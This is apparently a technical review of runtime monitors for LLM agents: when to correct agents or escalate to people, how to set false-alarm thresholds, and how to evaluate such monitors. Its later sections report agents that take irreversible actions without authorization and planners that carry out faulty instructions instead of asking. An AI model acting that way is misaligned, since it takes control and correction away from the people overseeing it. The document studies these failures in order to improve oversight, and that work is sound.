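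The researchers set the threshold to limit how many successful runs the monitor disturbs. For each successful training run, they took the highest value the monitor predicted at any step, using a version trained without that run. With 100 successful runs and a limit of 10%, they would set the threshold so that about ten of these highest values reach it. They tried limits of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% and kept the one with the best overall score on the training tasks. The limit isn't guaranteed to hold on new tasks, because they retrained the final monitor on all the training runs after setting the threshold.

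The table shows average scores on test tasks. For WebShop, the score measures how well the purchase matched the request.

| Tasks | Agent | No correction | VoS during the run | VoS after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Gemma | 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
| AppWorld | Qwen | 65.5 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 74.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 52.5 | 71.1 | 78.4 |
| WebShop | Gemma | 66.7 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
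| WebShop | Qwen | 62.5 | 65.6 | 67.1 |

VoS improved the score in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. Nearly half of the gain came from the two settings with Qwen on ALFWorld, and the average gain over the other ten was 4.9 points. Outside ALFWorld, waiting until the end of the run made little difference. Signals that only weakly predict failure midway through a run can apparently still help decide where to place a correction, at least when the monitor has trained on the same kind of task.

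Correcting every run once was much less dependable. It raised Qwen's score by 16.5 points on ALFWorld but lowered it by 9.9 points on AppWorld.

VoS beat the strongest of five earlier methods in 11 of 12 settings, with an average lead of 2.9 points across all 12. The exception was Qwen on WebShop during the run, where DIAL scored 66.0 and VoS 65.6, a difference smaller than the variation between tests. The researchers compared only the methods' triggers. They left out Agentic UQ's remembered doubts and repeated sampling, as well as DIAL's search. They also replaced Barbi and colleagues' communication resets with memory-based guidance, because a single agent has no conversation to reset.

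### Advice or another attempt

Going back to an earlier step gives the agent another attempt, which may succeed whatever the corrective message contains. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* therefore recommends comparing corrections at equal numbers of attempts. Li and colleagues similarly replayed runs from the same steps without a message and subtracted the resulting change in score from the change with a message.

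The gain from using VoS after the run on ALFWorld fell from 10.7 to 5.0 points for Gemma and from 25.9 to 17.3 for Qwen, so about half of Gemma's gain and a third of Qwen's came from the new attempt. The small gain from using VoS during the run disappeared for Qwen on AppWorld. VoS was still the best trigger in 10 of the 12 settings, so the advice also contributed.

The choice of correction mattered too. The table shows how many points Gemma gained when the researchers trained a separate monitor for each correction. The last row shows the gain with a monitor that could choose a different correction at each step.

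| Correction | AppWorld, during / after | ALFWorld, during / after | WebShop, during / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-based guidance | 4.6 / 4.5 | 8.1 / 10.7 | 5.8 / 5.5 |
| Reflection | 1.0 / 0.8 | 1.8 / 8.0 | 0.2 / 2.6 |
| Critic feedback | 0.2 / 2.2 | 2.7 / 5.6 | 4.2 / 5.1 |
| Stronger model | 1.5 / 1.9 | 3.1 / 5.5 | 3.7 / 4.6 |
| Chosen at each step | 4.9 / 3.5 | 7.4 / 9.2 | 5.5 / 4.7 |

Memory-based guidance was the best single correction throughout, and choosing between corrections rarely improved on it. Its advantage may come from the note of past mistakes, which the other corrections didn't have. The critic or the stronger model might do better with the same note.

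### What the monitor depends on

Training a monitor on measured outcomes improved Gemma's score on AppWorld when the monitor acted after the run. Li and colleagues kept the monitor the same and changed only what it learned to predict. Gemma scored 69.0 without correction and 69.3 with a monitor that had learned to predict failure. It scored 70.8 with DIAL's yes-or-no label of whether a correction helps, 71.6 with labels for whether each step was right, and 73.4 with the measured change in score. When the monitor acted during the run, Gemma scored 73.6 with the measured change and 72.1 to 72.6 with the alternatives, a gap small enough to be chance.

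The limit on disturbed runs also helped. Allowing VoS to correct nearly every run lowered its gain in nine of the 12 settings.

No single type of signal was enough in every setting. Monitors that used only self-evaluation, meaning P(True) and a variant of it, were the best single-type monitors in nine of the twelve settings. The monitor with all 14 signals was never more than 1.2 points below the best. Stated confidence was a poor substitute. Gemma stated 100% confidence at 86% of its AppWorld steps, and a monitor using only that signal achieved at most about a third of VoS's gain there.

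Writing the advice accounts for a small share of the cost of a correction compared with the steps the agent takes afterwards: 5.1% for Gemma on AppWorld and 6.5% for Qwen. Computing P(True) can take more compute, because the model has to reread the whole context at every step, which roughly doubles the tokens it processes. Caching the context reduces this to a few dozen extra tokens. Allowing up to five corrections per run added only modestly to the gain from the first.

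Most of the work comes before deployment, since the full table needed about 44 continuations for every original run. An operator who planned to use only memory-based guidance would need about 11, but would still have to collect them for each agent and type of task. The method also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, and access to token probabilities, which is why the researchers used open models of moderate size. A company whose agent sends real emails couldn't train VoS in this form without a simulation, and one whose agent uses a closed model would need different signals.

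### Correcting a team

When an agent works alone, a correction sent to it reaches everything that will act on it, but in a team, other agents may already have copied the mistake. For example, if a planner has told one agent to book a flight to the wrong city and another to find a hotel there, correcting the planner afterwards leaves the other two working from the old plan. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, warns that agents in such systems can act on inconsistent views of the task, and recommends recovering by going back to states that the system has checked.

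The best time to correct an agent may therefore be just before it sends a message. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* applied its reflection at this point in a research system where a planner assigns questions to several researcher agents. If the planner's confidence was low, it had to revise the plan before the researchers started. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system's reports scored 51.97 out of 100, compared with 50.62 without the method. The gain was small, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, but the correction required no changes to the researcher agents.

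If the message has already gone out, the monitor has to undo its effects. *CausalFlow* (2026), which repairs single-agent runs, re-executes every step after a changed one. In a team, those steps can belong to several agents. *DoVer* (2025) edits either the lead agent's plan or a message between agents, then replays the team's work from the suspected step. *MASIF* (2026) replaces one agent's wrong message with a version that fixes only the identified error and doesn't anticipate later steps. This restriction makes the replay a better test of whether the error mattered, because a replacement that also included the answer would make the run succeed even if it hadn't.

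When a monitor is unsure which agent is wrong, adding a hint to what an agent has just read can be safer than replacing it with a corrected version, because the agent keeps the original evidence and can still reject bad advice. The supervisor in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025), which reads the record of the whole team, can do either. It can also let the agent continue or ask another agent to check the facts.

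The harm can also spread between agents. *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (2026) notes that when two agents exchange their reasoning, an agent with a wrong answer may still offer evidence that helps the other, while weak reasoning may disturb a correct answer. It therefore counts changes from wrong to correct and from correct to wrong. For a team, the limit on disturbance should apply to the team's successful runs, not to each agent separately. If five monitors each independently disturbed 10% of successful runs, together they would disturb about 41%.

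A stepwise outcome table would be much larger for a team than for a single agent, because researchers would also have to choose which agents receive each correction. With four agents, every step has 15 possible groups of recipients. Testing only the messages that several agents read, such as a planner's instructions, would keep the number of replays manageable and cover the errors most likely to spread.

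## Setting the threshold and testing the monitor

Suppose a monitor flags 70% of failing runs and 15% of successful ones. If 200 of 1,000 runs fail, it flags 140 failures and 120 successes, so 54% of its alarms are correct. If only 50 fail, it flags 35 failures and about 142 successes, so 20% of its alarms are correct.

The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

odds that an alarm is right = (failing runs / successful runs) × (share of failing runs flagged / share of successful runs flagged)

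The last ratio is 0.70 / 0.15, or about 4.7, in both cases. To get back to 54% when agents fail only 5% of the time, the operator would have to cut the share of successful runs flagged from 15% to about 3% while still catching 70% of the failures.

Whether the monitor helps can also depend on how often the agent fails. For example, suppose the monitor interrupts 70% of failing runs and 15% of successful ones, and the correction rescues 20% of the failing runs it interrupts but ruins 10% of the successful ones. With 200 failures per 1,000 runs, the monitor rescues 28 runs and ruins 12. With 50 failures, it rescues 7 and ruins about 14. Replacing the agent with a better one can therefore make a useful monitor harmful, even if the threshold stays the same.

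### Checking after every step

Most monitors take a reading after every turn, and each reading can raise a false alarm. If five agents take 20 turns each, the monitor takes 100 readings. If each reading has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Readings from the same run are usually similar, which lowers this chance. It would be 1% if all 100 readings were identical.

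*Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* makes the general point in work on video tracking.

According to that 2026 paper, a test designed to be run once gives too many false alarms if someone repeats it as data accumulates and stops at the first significant result. The simplest correction is to divide the false-alarm limit by the number of tests. A 5% limit for the whole run leaves 0.05% for each of 100 tests, and the overall limit then holds however strongly the readings depend on each other. However, the threshold must be so high that at most one reading in 2,000 from successful runs crosses it. It therefore misses many failures, and estimating it takes thousands of readings.

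A monitor with well-calibrated scores can still flag many runs that would succeed. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 runs succeed. The monitor gives 700 runs a 20% chance of success, and 140 of them succeed. It gives the other 300 a 53% chance, and 160 succeed. The scores match the success rates, but a rule that flags runs below 40% would flag 140 of the 300 successful runs, or 47%, even if it checked each run only once.

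In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) tested such a rule on single agents. After each step, a second model estimated the chance that the run would succeed, and the rule flagged the run if the estimate ever fell below 0.4. On HotpotQA's multi-fact questions, the rule flagged 60% of the successful runs. Recalibrating the estimates didn't keep false alarms within the chosen limits either.

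### One threshold for the whole run

A monitor with a fixed threshold fires during a run if and only if the run's highest risk reading crosses that threshold. An operator can therefore collect the highest reading from each of a set of successful runs and choose a threshold that few of those readings cross. VoS used much the same method to limit how much it disturbed successful runs.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a simple version called *conformal risk control*. With n successful runs and a limit of ε on false alarms, the operator picks the most sensitive threshold for which

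(successful runs flagged + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 300 successful calibration runs and a 5% limit on false alarms, up to 14 of the runs may cross the threshold. This keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over possible sets of calibration runs, so an operator with an unlucky set may exceed it. Sadhuka and colleagues use a stricter version that keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen confidence. At 95% confidence, only 8 of the 300 runs may cross the threshold.

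The stricter version also needs a minimum number of successful runs. For a limit α and a chance δ of exceeding it, that number is ln δ / ln(1 − α), rounded up. With δ at 5%, a 5% limit requires 59 successful runs and a 1% limit requires 299. With fewer successful runs, the method sets an infinite threshold and the monitor never fires. An agent that succeeds one time in five would need about 300 runs to get 59 successes.

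Both versions assume that calibration runs and future runs are *exchangeable*, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of tasks and agents. This assumption would fail if future tasks were longer. For example, a threshold that raises a false alarm in 10% of 20-step runs would raise one in 19% of 40-step runs, if the two halves of each run are independent.

*CURA* (2026) tested such limits on agents that operate a computer. It split 290 successful runs into separate sets for fitting the monitor, choosing the threshold and testing, and repeated this 200 times. The last two columns below come from applying the odds formula to its results.

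| False-alarm limit | Successes flagged | Failures flagged | Alarms right if 20% of runs fail | Alarms right if 5% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 24% | 76% | 40% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 41% | 65% | 28% |
| 20% | 14.0% | 56% | 50% | 17% |

The monitor stayed within its limits on average, but at the 5% limit it missed three quarters of the failures. If only 5% of runs fail, most of its alarms are false at every setting.

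The choice of signal can matter more than the statistical method. Schirmer and colleagues monitored a small model, Mistral-7B, as it solved maths problems step by step. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of wrong solutions when its signal came from a separate model trained to check mathematical reasoning, but about half when it used Mistral's own token probabilities.

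### Adding up evidence

A fixed threshold responds only to the worst reading, so a run with many slightly bad steps may never cross it. Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, published in 1945, adds up evidence from every step. It compares how likely the observations would be if the run were healthy with how likely they would be if it were failing.

Suppose healthy agents repeat a failed command on 20% of steps and failing agents on 50%. The evidence of failure starts at 1. A repeat multiplies it by 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and a step without a repeat multiplies it by 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625.

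| Step | Repeats a failed command | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2.5 |
| 2 | No | 1.6 |
| 3 | Yes | 3.9 |
| 4 | Yes | 9.8 |
| 5 | Yes | 24.4 |

If α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and β is the accepted chance of clearing a failing run, Wald's test raises an alarm when the evidence reaches (1 − β) / α and clears the run when it falls to β / (1 − α). With α and β both at 5%, these boundaries are 19 and 1/19, so the monitor raises an alarm at step 5.

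In a healthy run, the evidence behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the expected amount stays the same. By *Ville's inequality*, the chance that such a process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If more than 5% of healthy runs reached 20, a gambler who started with 1 and stopped at 20 would have more than 1 on average, and the game wouldn't be fair. With a threshold of 20, the monitor can therefore check after every step, however long the run lasts, and raise false alarms in at most 5% of healthy runs.

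Statisticians call evidence of this kind an *e-process*. More generally, an e-process is any non-negative running score that never exceeds a player's wealth in a fair or unfavourable game, where the player starts with 1. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes Wald's ratio as one of the best-known ways to build one.

Wald's test assumes that a run is healthy or failing from the start, but an agent can work well for a while and then go wrong. After ten steps without a repeat, the evidence would fall to about 0.009, and the monitor would need nine repeats in a row to fire, compared with four at the start. *Adaptive auditing* addresses this by adding methods that look for a change partway through a run.

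### When observations depend on each other

Ville's inequality requires each bet to be fair given everything that has already happened, even if the steps aren't independent. Bets based on a simple model of the agent can easily fail this requirement. Suppose a healthy agent that has just repeated a command has a 60% chance of repeating it again. The next multiplier then averages 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 1.75 rather than 1, so evidence against a healthy run tends to grow. Messages between agents cause the same problem. If one agent quotes another's failed command and the monitor counts both, a single event multiplies the evidence by 6.25 instead of 2.5.

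Monitoring several agents also increases the chance of a false alarm. To account for this, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, divide the error limit among all the agents and actions they test. They study players in repeated games, not language models, but the arithmetic is the same. With one test for each of five agents and an overall limit of 5%, each agent's threshold rises from 20 to 100, regardless of how many turns the agents take. In the example above, an alarm would then require six repeats in a row instead of four. A less strict method in the same paper limits the expected proportion of alarms that are false, which allows more detections when there are many tests.

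Sadhuka and colleagues avoid assuming independence by training a classifier on past runs. At each step, the classifier reads all the verifier's scores so far and estimates the chance of success, from which they calculate the likelihood ratio. Because this ratio is only an estimate, Ville's threshold may not hold, so they set the threshold from the ratio's highest values in successful runs. The table shows their HotpotQA results with a false-alarm limit of 40%.

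| Rule | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score below 0.4 | 84% | 60% | 24 points |
| Raw score, threshold from successful runs | 36% | 12% | 24 points |
| Learned evidence, variant of Ville's threshold | 84% | 41% | 43 points |
| Learned evidence, threshold from successful runs | 78% | 31% | 47 points |

Changing the threshold on the raw score reduced one kind of error only by increasing the other. Learning from the whole sequence of scores nearly doubled the difference that determines the gain from restarts.

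In tests by Schirmer and colleagues, a single threshold caught about as many failures as the more complex E-valuator and caught them earlier. However, they measured delay only on the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches difficult cases late will look slower than one that misses them.

### Deciding when a debate can stop

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) applied Wald's test to debates between GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After each round, a judge, also Claude Opus 4.6, scored the agents' agreement from 0 to 1. The test compared the scores expected when the debate had settled on a right answer with those expected when it hadn't. It could stop the debate in either case, and debates ran for at most eight rounds.

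| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | One vote, no debate | 99.0% | 3 |
| GSM8K | Five rounds | 99.0% | 15 |
| GSM8K | Wald's test | 97.0% | 4.1 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | One vote, no debate | 94.4% | 3 |
| MMLU | Five rounds | 93.8% | 15 |
| MMLU | Wald's test | 94.2% | 32 |

On school maths, the test used about a quarter of the calls that a five-round debate needed, but a single vote used even fewer and was at least as accurate, so the debate was unnecessary. On MMLU, the test ran to the eight-round limit on 99.5% of questions. The judge's scores averaged 0.95 when the agents were wrong and 0.93 when they were right, so further rounds added almost no evidence.

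Morandi points out that the calibration data reveal this problem before deployment, but each calibration set had only 40 questions. At the accuracies in the table, we would expect two or three wrong answers on MMLU and probably none or one on GSM8K, so the estimated scores for wrong answers must rest on very few debates.

Debate rounds also aren't independent, because agents have read each other's earlier answers. Morandi simulated this with a 5% limit on each kind of error. With independent scores, the actual error rates were 1.5% and 1.7%. They rose to 4.4% and 4.8% at a correlation of 0.41, and to 6.5% and 7.2% at 0.6. The error rates stayed close to the limits because they started well below them. A test with weaker evidence per round might not have that margin.

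### Learning rules and betting on them

*Learn then Bet* combines this kind of evidence with rules that a person can read. The rules are built from yes-or-no facts about the run so far, such as whether the latest tool call failed or whether the agent has edited at least three times. A language model proposed kinds of fact, and varying their limits and time windows produced a pool of 5,356 facts, including negations. Each rule is a set of these facts, and the monitor marks a step as suspicious when all the facts in at least one rule are true.

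To choose the rules, the method tracks the share of steps marked as suspicious from step 50 onwards. It takes the highest share reached in each successful run and the lowest in each failed run, then searches for the rules that give the widest gap between the two groups. An error budget lets it ignore some runs, here 10% of the successes and 60% of the failures. With the best rules it found, the share stayed at or below 68% in all but 10% of successful training runs, and at or above 88% in at least 40% of failed ones.

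The monitor then bets against the midpoint, 78%. Each suspicious step multiplies the evidence by about 1.07 and each non-suspicious step multiplies it by about 0.77, so one non-suspicious step cancels about four suspicious ones. The monitor intervenes when the evidence reaches 100, which takes 73 steps even if every step is suspicious, so these settings can't give an early warning.

Two of the paper's examples reached the threshold at step 73. In one, the agent kept retrying an edit to text that wasn't in the file, and it would have failed its task. In the other, the agent had already changed the setting it was asked to change, and it would have succeeded. One of the rules still held because the agent had made at least two tool errors in its first 20 steps and few of its tests had failed since. People can read this rule, but it's hard to see why having few failed tests should count against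 a run.

The test ran a single coding agent, built on the small model Ministral 3 8B, on the 300 programming tasks in SWE-bench Lite. The method learned from 180 runs and stopped runs early among the other 120.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs finished | 120 | 88 |
| Successful runs | 22 | 19 |
| Success rate among finished runs | 18.33% | 21.59% |
| Tokens saved | 0 | 34.46% |

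The monitor stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones, a false-alarm rate of 13.64%. The agent solved three fewer tasks, and its success rate rose only because the monitor removed a larger share of the failures than of the successes. The saving was still worthwhile, because skipping 34.46% of the tasks at random would have saved about as many tokens but left only about 14 successes instead of 19. The paper doesn't compare the monitor with a plain step limit, which could also have saved many tokens if failed runs tend to be long.

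The threshold of 100 corresponds to α = 0.01, which limits false alarms from the betting alone to 1%. The total limit is 11% in the ideal case, because the learning may also ignore 10% of successful runs. The full bound also allows for the chance that the training runs were unusual. Only 34 of those runs were successful, so the paper's simplified formula gives a limit of at least 36% at 95% confidence, though its exact bound is tighter.

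The guarantee assumes that future successful runs are exchangeable with past ones, and likewise for failures. It also assumes that the learned monitor is stable, meaning that removing one training run hardly changes how often the monitor is expected to find steps suspicious. A computer has checked the proofs, so any doubt is about whether these assumptions hold for real agents. A search through thousands of facts using 180 runs could easily be unstable. The false-alarm rate was 3% on the training runs and 14% on the test runs, although both figures come from few successful runs.

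### What to compare the monitor with

To find out whether the alarms lead to better results, an operator has to test the whole system against simpler alternatives.

| Alternative | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| No intervention | Whether the system helps at all |
| The same number of interventions at random | Whether the timing matters |
| Intervening in every run | Whether it helps to be selective |
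| A trigger that uses only the step number | Whether the signal adds anything to elapsed time |

Earlier results show why each comparison is needed. Calling a stronger model at random steps produced more than two thirds of ReDAct's gain on household tasks. Giving every run the same advice helped one agent on those tasks but harmed it on phone apps. Lin and colleagues found that the step number often predicted failure better than agents' stated confidence did.

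A monitor that fires mostly late in runs differs from random triggers in timing as well as in which runs it flags. To separate these effects, an operator can keep the monitor's alarm times but assign each to another run, chosen at random from those that lasted at least that long.

A monitor should also be compared with alternatives that use the same amount of computation, including any extra attempts. For a monitor that only stops runs, the simplest alternative is skipping tasks at random. On one set of maths problems, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's accuracy with 84% of the tokens, which is hardly better than skipping 16% of the problems at random. Its best reported result was 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

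The results should list ruined runs separately from rescued ones, because a net change of zero can hide five of each.

The operator should fix the threshold before the final test and keep it fixed when testing a new model or type of task. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) follows this procedure for monitors that read a model's internal activations. It cites evidence that a monitor can rank runs well and still give poor first alerts when few false alarms are allowed. If the old threshold fails in the new setting, the operator can recalibrate it but must then test it again on fresh runs.

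It also helps to test the monitor on data where it should not fire. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, recommend such checks for monitors whose guarantees depend on exchangeable data. They studied forecasting systems in which the monitor controls updates to the model it watches, so its decisions change its later readings. On artificial exchangeable data, their monitor fired in at most 1 of 60 runs. Agents that receive corrections raise the same concern. After a hint, a run no longer resembles the undisturbed runs used for calibration, so a limit calibrated on those runs covers only the first alarm.

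### How many runs a test needs

Small tests can't detect small gains. The detective game had 180 test games, and teams won about 60% of them without help. If researchers play each game once with a monitor and once without, and chance affects the two results independently, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 180) ≈ 0.052

The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, or 10 percentage points. If the monitor really added 3 points, the test would find a statistically significant difference only about 9% of the time.

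The number of runs needed with each method, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between success rates p₁ and p₂, is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

| True improvement | Runs needed with each method |
|---|---|
| 60% to 75% | 150 |
| 60% to 70% | 350 |
| 60% to 65% | 1,470 |
| 60% to 63% | 4,130 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. Success rates near 100% vary less, but even there Morandi calculates a margin of error of about 4.4 points for 200 questions. No accuracy difference in the debate experiment was statistically significant, including the two-point drop on school maths.

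Researchers need fewer tasks if they test the agent with and without the monitor on the same ones. For example, if the monitor turns failure into success on 6.5% of tasks and success into failure on 3.5%, about 860 tasks are enough to detect the 3-point gain. Most of this advantage disappears if the agent's results vary a lot between attempts at the same task. Replaying runs from the moment of the alarm removes much of that variation, because the runs being compared are identical up to that point.

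Harm is harder to measure than the overall success rate because it can be measured only on successful runs. The 3 false alarms among 22 successes in the *Learn then Bet* test are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 35%. Even if a monitor ruined none of 59 successful runs, the operator could be only 95% confident that it ruins fewer than 5% of successful runs.

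## Handing the decision to a person

*Escalation* means passing a decision from the agents to a person. Unlike a stronger model, a person may know what the user meant or have the authority to approve a payment. But people take minutes over a step that takes an agent seconds, cost more, and make mistakes.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the automated checks on the company's coding agent, includes a case where a user asked the agent to cancel "my job" on a computing cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. It could instead have asked for the missing information (which job the user meant), asked for approval to delete the job it had found, or handed the user the task of finding and canceling the job.

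Clarification, approval and handover each require something different from the person. Lin and colleagues note that an agent that asks for clarification keeps control of the task, and that the question is wasted if the user doesn't know the answer either. Approval needs someone who has authority over the job and looks at it before agreeing. A handover needs someone who can do the work and has time to find out what the agent has already done.

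### A robot that asks when several actions are plausible

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) gave an early and clear rule for when a robot should ask a person for help. Its system, KnowNo, uses a language model to plan a robot's actions. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model writes four possible next steps, A to D, and the system adds E for "an option not listed here". KnowNo then asks the model which option is right and reads the probability it gives each letter. It keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

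The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, which belongs to the same family as the conformal risk control in the previous section. The researchers collect N example situations and label the correct step in each. An example's score is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct step, so a high score means that the model underrated it. For an accepted error rate ε, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position

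(N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

If that score is q, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 19 examples and an error rate of 15%, the position is 20 × 0.85 = 17. If the 17th score is 0.70, the threshold is 0.30. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.90, only that option is above the threshold, and the robot goes ahead.

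The guarantee holds because, if a new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 20. The score therefore has at least a 17 in 20 chance of being no higher than q, and whenever it is, the set contains the correct step. If the person always picks the correct step when it is there, the robot completes at least 85% of its tasks. Like the simpler false-alarm limit in the previous section, this guarantee holds only on average. Under Ren and colleagues' formula, one must calibrate for about 89% to be 99% sure of achieving 85% with their particular set of 400 examples. For tasks with several steps, they score each example run by the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct step, so one threshold covers the whole run.

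The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate, because KnowNo asks for help more often when the model is worse. On kitchen tasks, it asked in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM-2L and in 86% with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E. The plans from both models met the 85% target.

KnowNo can require frequent help from a person. In a test where the robot sorted toy food according to someone's preferences, the target success rate was 75%. KnowNo completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of tasks and at 58% of all steps. A simpler rule, which adds options in order of probability until their total probability passes a set level, needed help at 72% of steps for about the same success rate.

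The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes every relevant object, that the robot can carry out the chosen step, and that the person never makes a mistake. If a robot asks for help in 67% of cases and the person chooses wrongly in a tenth of those, the guaranteed success rate could fall from 85% to about 78%.

### Agents that ask about unclear instructions

Software agents often have to ask the user an open question instead of offering a list of actions. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) describes a system in which one agent looks for missing information and another writes the code. On programming tasks with details removed, the system solved 69.4%, compared with 61.2% for an ordinary single agent. An agent with the full instructions solved 70.8%, so the system closed most of the gap. The system asked more questions on harder tasks.

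That pattern doesn't show that the system asked the right questions. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods that leave the decision to the model, including that system, often miss necessary questions. *CONTRA*'s own method searches widely for questions whose answers would change the program, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, it best balanced asking necessary questions and avoiding needless ones for all four agents tested.

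*ClarEval* (2026) gives an example in which the user wants to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether that meant sorting it, and in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the structure of the items and took three turns to ask about order. CodeLlama-70B sorted the list by ID without asking anything.

A question is most useful when its answer narrows down the user's goal. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask such questions by rewarding each one according to how far its answer shifted belief towards the user's true goal. For example, if a customer has four orders and might want to cancel any of them, the answer to "Which order?" identifies the one to cancel. On simulated customer-service tasks, the training raised success by 3.7% over an agent that never asked questions, and added only 0.3 steps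 per task.

Even an informative question can be unnecessary. An agent booking a room for "four or five people" needn't ask how many are coming if every free room seats ten. If the agent doubts its own action rather than the request, the user may have nothing to add. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) separates these two kinds of doubt. Its test tasks include instructions such as "put a mug somewhere", which leave out a detail only the user can supply.

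In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compared the value of asking the user with that of the agent's other options. At 1,036 points in single-agent runs, they copied the state of a simulated environment and tried every available option: asking the user, searching for information, taking an action that could be undone, or taking one that couldn't. The agent then finished the run from each copy without further restrictions. In 4.3% of the copies that began with a question, the agent still went on to take an irreversible action without the required authorization.

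The researchers used these results to train a controller to choose the next option, and it raised a small agent's average score by up to about 0.06. Of five rules for limiting the controller's influence, only one still showed a benefit after they adjusted for the mix of tasks. Under that rule, the controller returned control to the agent after choosing the same option three times in a row.

### Agents that go ahead anyway

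Many models don't ask a person when left to themselves. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested robot planners on 6,069 instructions that they should have questioned or declined, each with a photograph of the scene. Some instructions referred to an object that wasn't there, and others to "the wooden block" when there were several. The most cautious model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, questioned or declined 39.0% of the instructions, and Google's specialised robot planner did so for 16.5%. Averaged over six models, the rate was 41.3% when the object was missing and only 2.6% when several objects fitted the description. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 less cautious.

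Telling the models that they could abstain raised the robot planner's abstention rate from 18.2% to 90.8% on a sample of 1,000 instructions, and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 15.4% to 88.3%. Much of the original failure therefore came from how the models interpreted their task. But every instruction in the benchmark was faulty, so a planner that refused everything would have scored 100%. The test doesn't show how many sensible instructions the more cautious planners would have refused. Guessing is also sometimes acceptable, since moving one of several similar blocks does little harm if the robot can put it back.

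Software agents show the same tendency. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested agents without the evidence they needed to justify a consequential action, and found that they may proceed anyway. The agents reacted more strongly when the person making the request contradicted the evidence than when the evidence was missing. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents whose searches kept failing often recognized that a result was useless, but rarely stopped searching because of it. An operator can't assume that an agent will act on its own doubts, so the rule for escalating has to be outside the agent.

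### How often agents ask and people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best data on real use, covering late 2025 and early 2026. People with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in 5% of turns, and more experienced people did so in about 9%. The more experienced people also let the agent run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. Experienced users seem to have moved from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

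Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather test results or other diagnostic information in 21%, and to seek approval in 11%. Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. When people interrupted, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

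A Claude model assigned these reasons, and the figures come from one company's product. The figures don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments, and Anthropic warns that some of the agent's questions may have been unnecessary.

### What people approve

Claude Code originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. The 97% approval rate could be reasonable if nearly all the requested actions were safe.

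In a controlled experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the check had missed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

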